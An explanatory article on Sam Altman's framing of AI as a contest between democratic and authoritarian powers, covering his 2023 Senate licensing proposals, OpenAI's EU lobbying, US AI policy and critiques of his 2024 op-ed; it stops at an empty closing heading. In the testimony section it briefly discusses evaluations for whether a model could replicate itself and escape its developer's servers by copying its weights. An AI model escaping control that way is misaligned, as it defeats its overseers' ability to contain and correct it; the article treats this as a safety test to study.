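# Sam Altman's "democratic AI versus authoritarian AI" framing

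## What is the argument, and who is making it?

Since July 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, has described the future of artificial intelligence as a choice between two outcomes. In what he calls democratic AI, the United States and its allies lead the technology and spread its benefits. In what he calls authoritarian AI, governments and movements that reject their values lead it and use it to entrench their own power. His 2024 examples of such governments were China and Russia. He wrote in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

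The framing relies on a race argument, which holds that the safest course is for the more responsible side to build the most powerful AI first. Altman was still using a version of the contrast two years later. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) quotes him asking on a podcast that August whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty". By then he counted control by a single company or a single government among the dangers.

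### Altman and OpenAI

Altman, Elon Musk and several others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now its president, left the payments company Stripe that year, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Altman, who had been running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back within days.

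OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* states the company's mission as "to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at human level, though Altman has called the term weakly defined. The commitment goes back to OpenAI's 2018 charter. Altman restated the company's aims in *Our principles*, published in April 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that the restatement had a more political tone, with less about a future AGI and more about who holds power.

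OpenAI is no longer simply a non-profit. Its business is now called OpenAI Group PBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original non-profit still has a say in the business, though critics think it is a small one. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against how OpenAI restructured, describes safety and security decisions in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) as the "narrow domain" in which the non-profit kept total control.

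OpenAI's main product is ChatGPT, a chatbot released on 30 November 2022. By the company's own count, 1.2 billion people use it each week and more than 100 million pay for it. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version, gave the first figure in a November 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. OpenAI disclosed the second at a press briefing on 2 December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

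The revenue figures need more care, since OpenAI has not listed its shares and much of what circulates comes from unnamed people. The firmest number is about $10 billion a quarter, which Mediasat attributes to the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. It matches what one anonymous source told Bloomberg about the third quarter of 2026, in a report published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A larger figure, $50 billion, is an annualized measure that adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. In a growing business, this comes to more than four times the last quarter's revenue. Friar has said publicly that the measure was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal text,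 said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Reuters could not immediately verify that report, as The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes.

OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. Its operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites The Information. Investors in the latest funding round still valued the company at $1.25 trillion, and it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Its closest rival, Anthropic, reported about $17 billion of revenue for the same quarter, though the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. Altman therefore has a large financial interest in who buys American AI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews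 his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* remarks that his pitch for exporting it to friendly states is also a fair description of OpenAI's market.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the most capable models change from year to year, lawmakers who want to regulate them need a fixed threshold, and they often base it on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip that performs a million billion operations a second, roughly the rated speed of the Nvidia H100, would need about 3,200 years to reach that number. Ten thousand of them running at full speed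 would need about four months. This is why discussions of the subject keep returning to data centres, the buildings that house such chips by the thousand, and to the power stations that supply them.

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Most AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model, and no one can recall it. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. In July 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a far larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

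Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. The idea is that a country that can't buy the best chips in bulk will train weaker models, or train them later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of these chips.

Other terms describe what domestic rules require of a developer before it releases a model. Under licensing, a developer needs a government permit to build or release models above a set capability, and the government can withdraw that permit. Prior approval means that the government must clear a model before its release, much as drug regulators clear a new medicine; a licence to release is one form of it. Lighter rules leave the decision with the company but require it to disclose risks, let in outside auditors or report accidents. In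 an October 2026 interview with Politico, Altman said he had called for "lighter touch" regulation. *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), from Common Dreams, a progressive site hostile to Altman, quotes the interview.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People who worry about it usually mean either misuse, such as using a model to design a pathogen, or a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop. Altman has spoken of both. He warned in New Delhi in February 2026 that highly capable biological models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, according to CiOL's *100 Million Users, a 2-Year AGI Timeline* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a post from that September in which he named loss of human control and the concentration of power in one person or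 company as ways AI could go very badly.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. In the New Delhi speech, Altman suggested that early versions might arrive within two years, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong. He also proposed international oversight, perhaps through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Voice&Data's *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power* (2026) reports. OpenAI expects AI to speed up its own development. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, say they expect AI systems to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers.

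The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning in Washington. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms have the same legal definition for now. A White House document on super intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

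### Federal policy since 2023

President Joe Biden set the first broad federal policy on frontier models with an executive order of 30 October 2023. For those models, the order relied mainly on disclosure. Developers had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need a licence. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the declared aim of policy.

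Much of the argument since then has been about state regulation. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and states have filled the gap. California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The technology industry would like federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, but has not got one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

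Trump turned to executive action instead. His order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Six months after the December order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's efforts.

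The administration has both loosened and tightened restrictions on Chinese access to chips. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None of the approved chips had left for China by that date, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped sending H200s there. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

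The administration's dealings with the AI companies have stayed voluntary. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 19 November, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology needed watching but that the United States opposed any strict regulation of it, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta" de la IA*. On 3 December officials met the signatories to settle dates. The companies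 are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress may still take a different approach. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is already revising it. The bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Her revision would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

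### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposes licensing |
| 25 July 2024 | The Washington Post publishes his op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI |
| 7 May 2025 | OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries, its programme of deals with governments |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman testifies before the Senate Commerce Committee and warns against prior approval |
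| February 2026 | In New Delhi he calls democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward", CiOL reports |
| 26 April 2026 | Altman publishes a new statement of OpenAI's principles |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI calls for an international body that could slow AI development, The Decoder reports |
| August 2026 | Altman speaks of a choice between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", News Anyway reports |
| 14 September 2026 | He warns of lost human control and of concentrated power, The Free Press Journal reports |
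| 4 October 2026 | Politico publishes the "lighter touch" interview, which Common Dreams quotes |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence, The Free Press Journal reports |

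## What did Altman ask the Senate for in 2023?

On 16 May 2023, fourteen months before the op-ed appeared, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that could stop companies like his from releasing a model. He was testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems.

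The senators were receptive, partly because several regretted not regulating social media. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

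### Three proposals

Altman was most specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. He first proposed an agency that would license any project above a set level of capability and could later revoke the license.

His second request was for safety standards built around dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious damage if someone misused it or lost control of it. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can replicate itself and escape "into the wild", which would mean copying its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. Altman (2023) wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, that OpenAI had already tried something similar before releasing GPT-4, when it arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit,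 to make a preliminary evaluation of how far the model could act autonomously. The proposal would have required a model to pass such tests before its developer could deploy it.

Altman's third proposal was independent audits. He wanted experts from outside both the company and the agency to say whether a model met the stated safety thresholds, including percentage scores on particular questions.

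Altman was more cautious on paper. In his prepared statement, he said that the government should "consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives to comply. Answering senators' follow-up questions on 22 June, Altman (2023) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. The government can use registration to learn who is building what, but it needs licensing to refuse permission. A law that required only registration would therefore have fitted the prepared statement but fallen well short of what he described to Kennedy.

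Marcus wanted much the same as Altman and in some respects more. He asked for a safety review before wide release, like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and for an agency that could recall products already in use. PBS's *Watch live* noted that Montgomery disagreed with the other two. She wanted what IBM called "precision regulation", which sets rules for particular uses of AI, such as elections, rather than for the underlying technology. Under her approach, a company could build a more powerful model without anyone's permission and would face duties only once somebody put that model to a risky use.

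### How the licence would have worked

Altman offered no draft law, but his answers allow a partial reconstruction of what a developer would have faced.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest approach would be to set a threshold for the amount of computing that goes into a model, which could move up or down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can change people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation, and one that could help create novel biological agents.

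Each trigger has a practical weakness. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so a regulator can require an application in advance. But computing is only a proxy for danger, and a more efficient training method can produce the same capability below the threshold. Capabilities are a closer measure of danger, but a developer can't measure them until the model is at least partly trained. This is a problem for Altman's scheme, which in his opening statement covered "development and release". He did not explain how a company would show that a model was safe enough to train before training it. Biden's executive order, five months later, used a computing threshold, but only to trigger reporting.

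It is also unclear whether anything on the market in 2023 would have needed a licence. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for it. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, more narrowly, that the scheme was not meant for what models could do "today" and would matter as the field approached AGI. In his written answers, he again confined licensing to future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". But earlier in the hearing he had named the ability of existing models to manipulate and persuade as one of his areas of greatest concern, so a strict reading of the threshold he suggested might have covered GPT-4.

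Altman was more consistent about who should be exempt. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers, though "some rules" might still apply to them. This exemption was for less capable models, and nothing he said would have excused a start-up or an open-source group whose model crossed the threshold. He also acknowledged to another senator that a smaller model can still cause great harm.

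Developers of models above the threshold would have had to meet conditions that Altman said should include risk assessments before deployment, state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. He pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries where licences are common. He left unresolved whether an AI licence would cover the company or each model, and these precedents differ on that point. A licensed bank can launch most products without further approval, while drug makers also need approval for each drug. A company licence would have let OpenAI keep releasing models while in good standing, but licensing each model would have required prior approval for every major release. Altman's demand that each model pass specific tests before deployment suggests the latter.

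A company could not have sold a model that failed those tests, and the penalty for breaking the rules would have been the loss of its licence. Graham suggested to Altman that a firm would have a strong incentive to behave if an agency could put it out of business, and Altman agreed that revocation should "clearly" be among the agency's powers. Neither of them discussed appeals, or what should happen to the weights of a model that had failed. The second omission matters because a dangerous model that is never sold could still escape from the company's servers, as in Altman's example, or be stolen.

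The tests barely existed. Kennedy asked in a follow-up for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before OpenAI deploys it, and Altman described a process instead. A safety board at the company reviewed models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of a certain type of output that a model should refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable enough point. Altman enclosed OpenAI's published report on GPT-4's risks and said that standard evaluations for dangerous capabilities were still a subject of research. A licensing agency founded that summer would have had to develop its own standard for passing, probably with a lot of help from the companies it would license.

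Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em".

### An IAEA for superintelligence

Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no authority over a laboratory in another country. Altman replied that the United States should act first but that effective rules would have to be global, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he thought American power over the supply of advanced chips and over the few companies that used them at scale made it workable. Export controls use the same power to hold China back, but Altman suggested that it could bring other countries into a shared set of standards.

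Six days later he developed the comparison in a post with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) starts from the claim that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. It proposes an international authority to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Tracking computing and energy use would help it find projects to inspect. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law.

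The IAEA is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog and dates from 1957, according to International Business Times' report on the post, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. When the agency finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council. It cannot close a reactor, and national regulators issue the permits for power stations. OpenAI's proposed authority would have been considerably stronger than the IAEA, since it could have directly limited the deployment of a private company's product. Its inspectors would also have had a different task, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours. This is presumably why the post focuses on tracking computing and energy, which are harder to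 hide.

The same post contains a more radical idea, which attracted less attention. It suggests that the leading projects might merge into one run by major governments, or agree to limit how fast the most capable systems improve each year, to keep development safe and give society time to adapt. A yearly limit would bind whoever was ahead, and OpenAI was then widely regarded as the leader. Such a limit is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead at all costs.

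OpenAI also wanted to keep the regime narrow. It said the authority should focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold should face no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI argued in the post that stopping work on superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult. The potential benefits were enormous, costs were falling every year and more groups kept joining in, so a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. Altman's later race argument shares the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway. In May 2023, eight days before he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, he concluded from that premise that the leading developers needed to coordinate.

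### American leadership and China

Altman already used much of the vocabulary of the 2024 op-ed in his 2023 Senate testimony. In his opening statement, he said that powerful AI must be developed with "democratic values in mind" and that "this means that US leadership is critical". He made a similar link in his prepared statement, promising that OpenAI would work with policymakers to maintain American leadership in key areas of AI.

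China came up mostly because senators raised it. Graham said no world organisation would get this right without doing something about China. Altman answered that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some set of controls needed global effect. Later Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He presented this as a danger to avoid when designing the agency, which he still wanted, and he raised it again in his 2025 testimony.

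Welch preferred to settle American rules before getting into international talks, but Altman told him there was "a way to do both". At the hearing, Altman presented American leadership as a reason for the United States to write the first rules and persuade others to join. The clearest difference from the op-ed is that he did not divide the future into a democratic outcome and an authoritarian one, or claim that there was no third option.

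Some senators talked more like participants in a race than anyone else in the room. Marcus had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked Altman whether he agreed with it. Altman said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar clock pause", though he expected that developers would sometimes need to stop. (In Hendrix's rush transcript, this reply appears under Hawley's name.) Blumenthal then warned that adversaries were moving ahead and that the world would not wait. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody would pause because "this thing is a race".

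In these documents, "democratic" also referred to who governs AI. Altman told Booker that society as a whole should set the values that AI systems follow, and OpenAI wrote that "people around the world" should decide the limits democratically. An American lead in AI would not by itself give the public that role.

### Would licensing have protected OpenAI?

A market leader can gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Marcus raised this objection at the hearing, although he supported an agency. He called the danger regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. He said the government might appear to act while the rules did little except "keep out the little players". Hawley was more sceptical. He thought agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he proposed giving people harmed by AI a clear right to sue.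 Marcus thought lawsuits were a useful addition but too slow to rely on, since a case can take a decade.

Altman had answered Marcus's point about small firms just before Marcus made it, telling Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and on the few others in the lead. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) highlighted this theme and contrasted his attitude with earlier technology executives'. Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which would weaken the suspicion that he sought personal profit, though the company still had its own interest.

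The threshold would protect small companies that build modest models, because the licensing rules would never apply to them. It would do less for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold and then get permission under standards that the leaders had helped write. Altman had proposed that a "broad range of experts and organizations" develop and update those standards, and the firms with the most experience testing frontier models would inevitably have had a strong voice among them. However, training a frontier model was already so expensive that safety tests might have added fairly little to the cost. Delay and uncertainty could well have hurt a challenger more than the cost of the tests.

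Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in it. He said that fewer developers at the frontier would be easier to watch, but that there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice. He expected few companies to be able to train such models in any case, because of the resources required. Altman later listed the burden on smaller firms among the "many open questions" in designing a licensing scheme, along with how to define the models it would cover.

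### Lobbying in Brussels

While Congress was holding hearings, the European Union was already writing a law, the AI Act. It sorts systems by risk and places the heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on those it classes as high-risk. On 20 June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*) that OpenAI had tried to keep its general-purpose models out of that class. Time had obtained documents from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

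In the central document, a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also objected to a proposed amendment that could have classed a system as high-risk if it produced content that people might mistake for human work. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and instead gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the documents cannot show how much OpenAI influenced the result. OpenAI told Time that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request, that the draft law had changed a great deal since then, and that it still supported the EU's goal of making AI safe.

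The paper shows the commercial effect of Altman's threshold. In both Brussels and Washington, OpenAI's position left the products it was then selling outside the strictest rules and reserved those rules for later models. The paper does not prove that Altman misled the Senate, because it dates from eight months before the hearing and two months before ChatGPT's release, and it concerned a model that he would not have wanted to license in the United States either.

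Altman's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to explain by timing. Eight days after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

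## What does the 2024 op-ed argue, and have its claims held up?

Altman's op-ed in the Washington Post, *Who will control the future of AI?*, took the idea of American leadership from his Senate testimony and made everything else depend on it. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI will develop in one of two ways. Either the United States and its allies advance a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it, or nations and movements that do not share their values use AI to expand their own power.
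2. There is no third option.
3. Authoritarian regimes will keep the benefits of AI to themselves. If they take the lead, they will also force companies in other countries to share user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons.
4. The United States leads now but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous amounts to overtake it.
5. Democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has let companies, entrepreneurs and academics innovate.
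6. The United States should therefore lead a coalition of like-minded countries to keep the lead, and its government and technology industry should start on this now.

The argument also assumes that the side in the lead will decide how everyone else uses AI, a premise Altman did not defend. This would be plausible if the leader got so far ahead that nobody ever caught up. It is much less plausible if rivals are only months behind, since they could soon do most of what the leader can do now. The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead, which Altman did not estimate.

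The second premise, that AI's future must be either democratic or authoritarian, is the weakest. A democratic government could turn AI on its own citizens, or a company could end up with more power than any government. The United States and China could also both have very capable AI for a long time without either controlling the other, which fairly describes 2026. Altman may have meant the premise mainly to hurry policymakers, but he returned to it at the end, where he appealed to history and wrote of "our only choice". Without it, he would be arguing for a coalition as one good policy among several.

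### The four demands

Altman's first demand was that AI companies, with the government's help, develop better defences for their data centres so that hackers could not steal model weights or training data. A thief who copied the weights would get the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing.

Second, he asked for far more infrastructure, "from data centers to power plants". He compared it with the early laying of fibre-optic cable, which he credited with keeping the United States at the centre of the digital economy for decades. He also wanted investment in training engineers and researchers. The day before the op-ed appeared, he told Axios that state governments also had to do more about power, water and manufacturing, and that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington. He did not say how much the infrastructure would cost or how government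 and industry should split the cost.

Altman's third demand was for a "commercial diplomacy" policy. He asked only for "clarity" about how the government means to apply export controls and foreign investment rules, although GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes this as a call for additional export controls. Clear rules could be more useful than strict ones to companies hoping to build overseas, because they would learn which chips, training data and code they could put in data centres abroad, and which were so sensitive that they might have to stay in the United States.

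In a passage that most summaries leave out, Altman wrote that making open-source models readily available to developers in the coalition's countries would strengthen the American advantage. At the time, OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It released gpt-oss a year after the op-ed, and in July 2026 it joined an industry letter urging Washington not to impose broad restrictions on downloadable models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) nevertheless describes Altman as trying to be on both sides of the dispute over such restrictions.

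Altman's last demand was for new ways to set global norms for AI, especially on safety. He wanted a role for the global south (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and said that the United States would have to keep up a dialogue with China. Although the op-ed opens with China as one of the governments that the coalition exists to beat, the two positions are compatible, since the United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while competing with it. But Altman gave the dialogue only one sentence and did not say what the United States should ask of China or offer in return.

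Altman suggested three possible models for a global body, including the IAEA, which he had cited as a precedent in 2023 but now called just one potential model. Another would link the AI safety institutes that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up, and add an investment fund. Countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their computing capacity.

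His third model was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that the US government set up in 1998 to coordinate the internet's address system. Unlike the IAEA, ICANN has no inspectors looking for dangerous activity. It works largely because a network that left the system would cut itself off from everyone else. An AI developer that ignored a safety norm would face no comparable penalty and might get to market sooner. ICANN is therefore a better model for agreeing on technical standards than for restraining a company or country that wants to do something risky.

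Altman did not repeat his 2023 requests for licensing, mandatory tests and independent audits, though he did not argue against them. The four demands would not have required OpenAI to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

### First responses

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for binding safety rules, criticized the op-ed's safety proposals on the day it was published. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls. But he called the safety component "vaporware", a term for a product that is announced but never shipped. He said Altman wanted investments that would help his business and had only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. The group repeated the charge that October in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable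 Craving for Power* (2024).

Green-Lowe's reading of the text is accurate. Two of the four demands, infrastructure and security, would have brought public help to companies like OpenAI fairly soon, while the safety demand had no date, no draft rule and three alternative designs. Altman presented his strategy as the way to minimise AI's risks as well as to beat authoritarian rivals, so it was reasonable to ask which part would reduce those risks, even if an op-ed about foreign policy need not contain a domestic safety bill.

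Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a "national champion", and that every emerging technology industry claims to be essential to American power to win government subsidies. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that Altman had not mentioned how AI's electricity use would affect the climate. She also found it ironic that he worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI, but not about OpenAI taking that data from the people who created it.

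GZERO Media suggested that Altman might have published detailed proposals because Kamala Harris's entry had made the presidential election a toss-up. This is doubtful because Joe Biden had withdrawn only four days before the op-ed appeared. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won.

Ma noted that a few weeks before the op-ed, OpenAI had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), would join its board's safety and security committee. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance programmes in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI. His suspicion is relevant to the op-ed's claim that there is no third option, because a democracy ran the programmes he exposed.

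### Where the contrast came from

Altman cited two foreign sources for the idea that rivals were trying to overtake the United States. One was Vladimir Putin, whom he quoted as warning that the country that wins the AI race will "become the ruler of the world". Putin did say this, to students at the start of the Russian school year in September 2017. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) notes that Putin also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology.

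Altman quotes Putin accurately and correctly describes the remark as a warning. But he placed it just after a sentence about governments that want to overtake the United States, so most readers would take it for a statement of Russian ambition. Putin's promise to share is weak evidence of what Russia would do, but his remark is also weak evidence that Russia was seriously trying to take the lead. No Russian developer has since released a model that ranks with the best American or Chinese ones.

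The op-ed also cites China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, which comes from a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Altman's paraphrase is fair, since DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the 2030 goal as bringing China's AI to "world-leading levels" and making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center". The plan also called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and for some of its AI technologies to be world-leading by 2025. With the success of its open-weight models in 2025, China arguably met the 2025 target.

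Altman did not mention two other passages in the plan that bear on his argument. One of the plan's four basic principles is "Open-Source and Open", which does not fit his picture of a regime that hoards the technology, although the same principle calls for military and civilian researchers to share their results. The plan also recommends AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" as a tool for maintaining social stability. This passage supports his fears better than the 2030 target does, since many democracies also want to lead the world in AI.

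The contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI was already common in Washington. Its best-known official version came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led the commission. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called the contest with China "a values competition" and said that "the AI future can be democratic". It also mentioned China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade and asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending.

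Altman's coalition closely resembles the Emerging Technology Coalition that NSCAI's *Chapter 15* proposed. In that plan, like-minded countries would coordinate export controls, investment screening and technical standards, and would offer other countries an alternative to digital infrastructure made in China. Altman's proposed dialogue with Beijing also has a precedent, since the commission recommended regular high-level talks about emerging technology, as VentureBeat reported.

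The commission was more worried about democracies than Altman was. It listed democratic backsliding as a separate danger, in countries whose governments "may be tempted to utilize digital tools in ways that undermine liberal values". Schmidt and Work added that technology had fuelled extremism at home and that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford the most important advances. Altman adopted the commission's contrast and most of its remedies, but his 2024 op-ed left out these warnings, each of which describes a future that fits neither of his two options.

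### Did authoritarian states keep AI to themselves?

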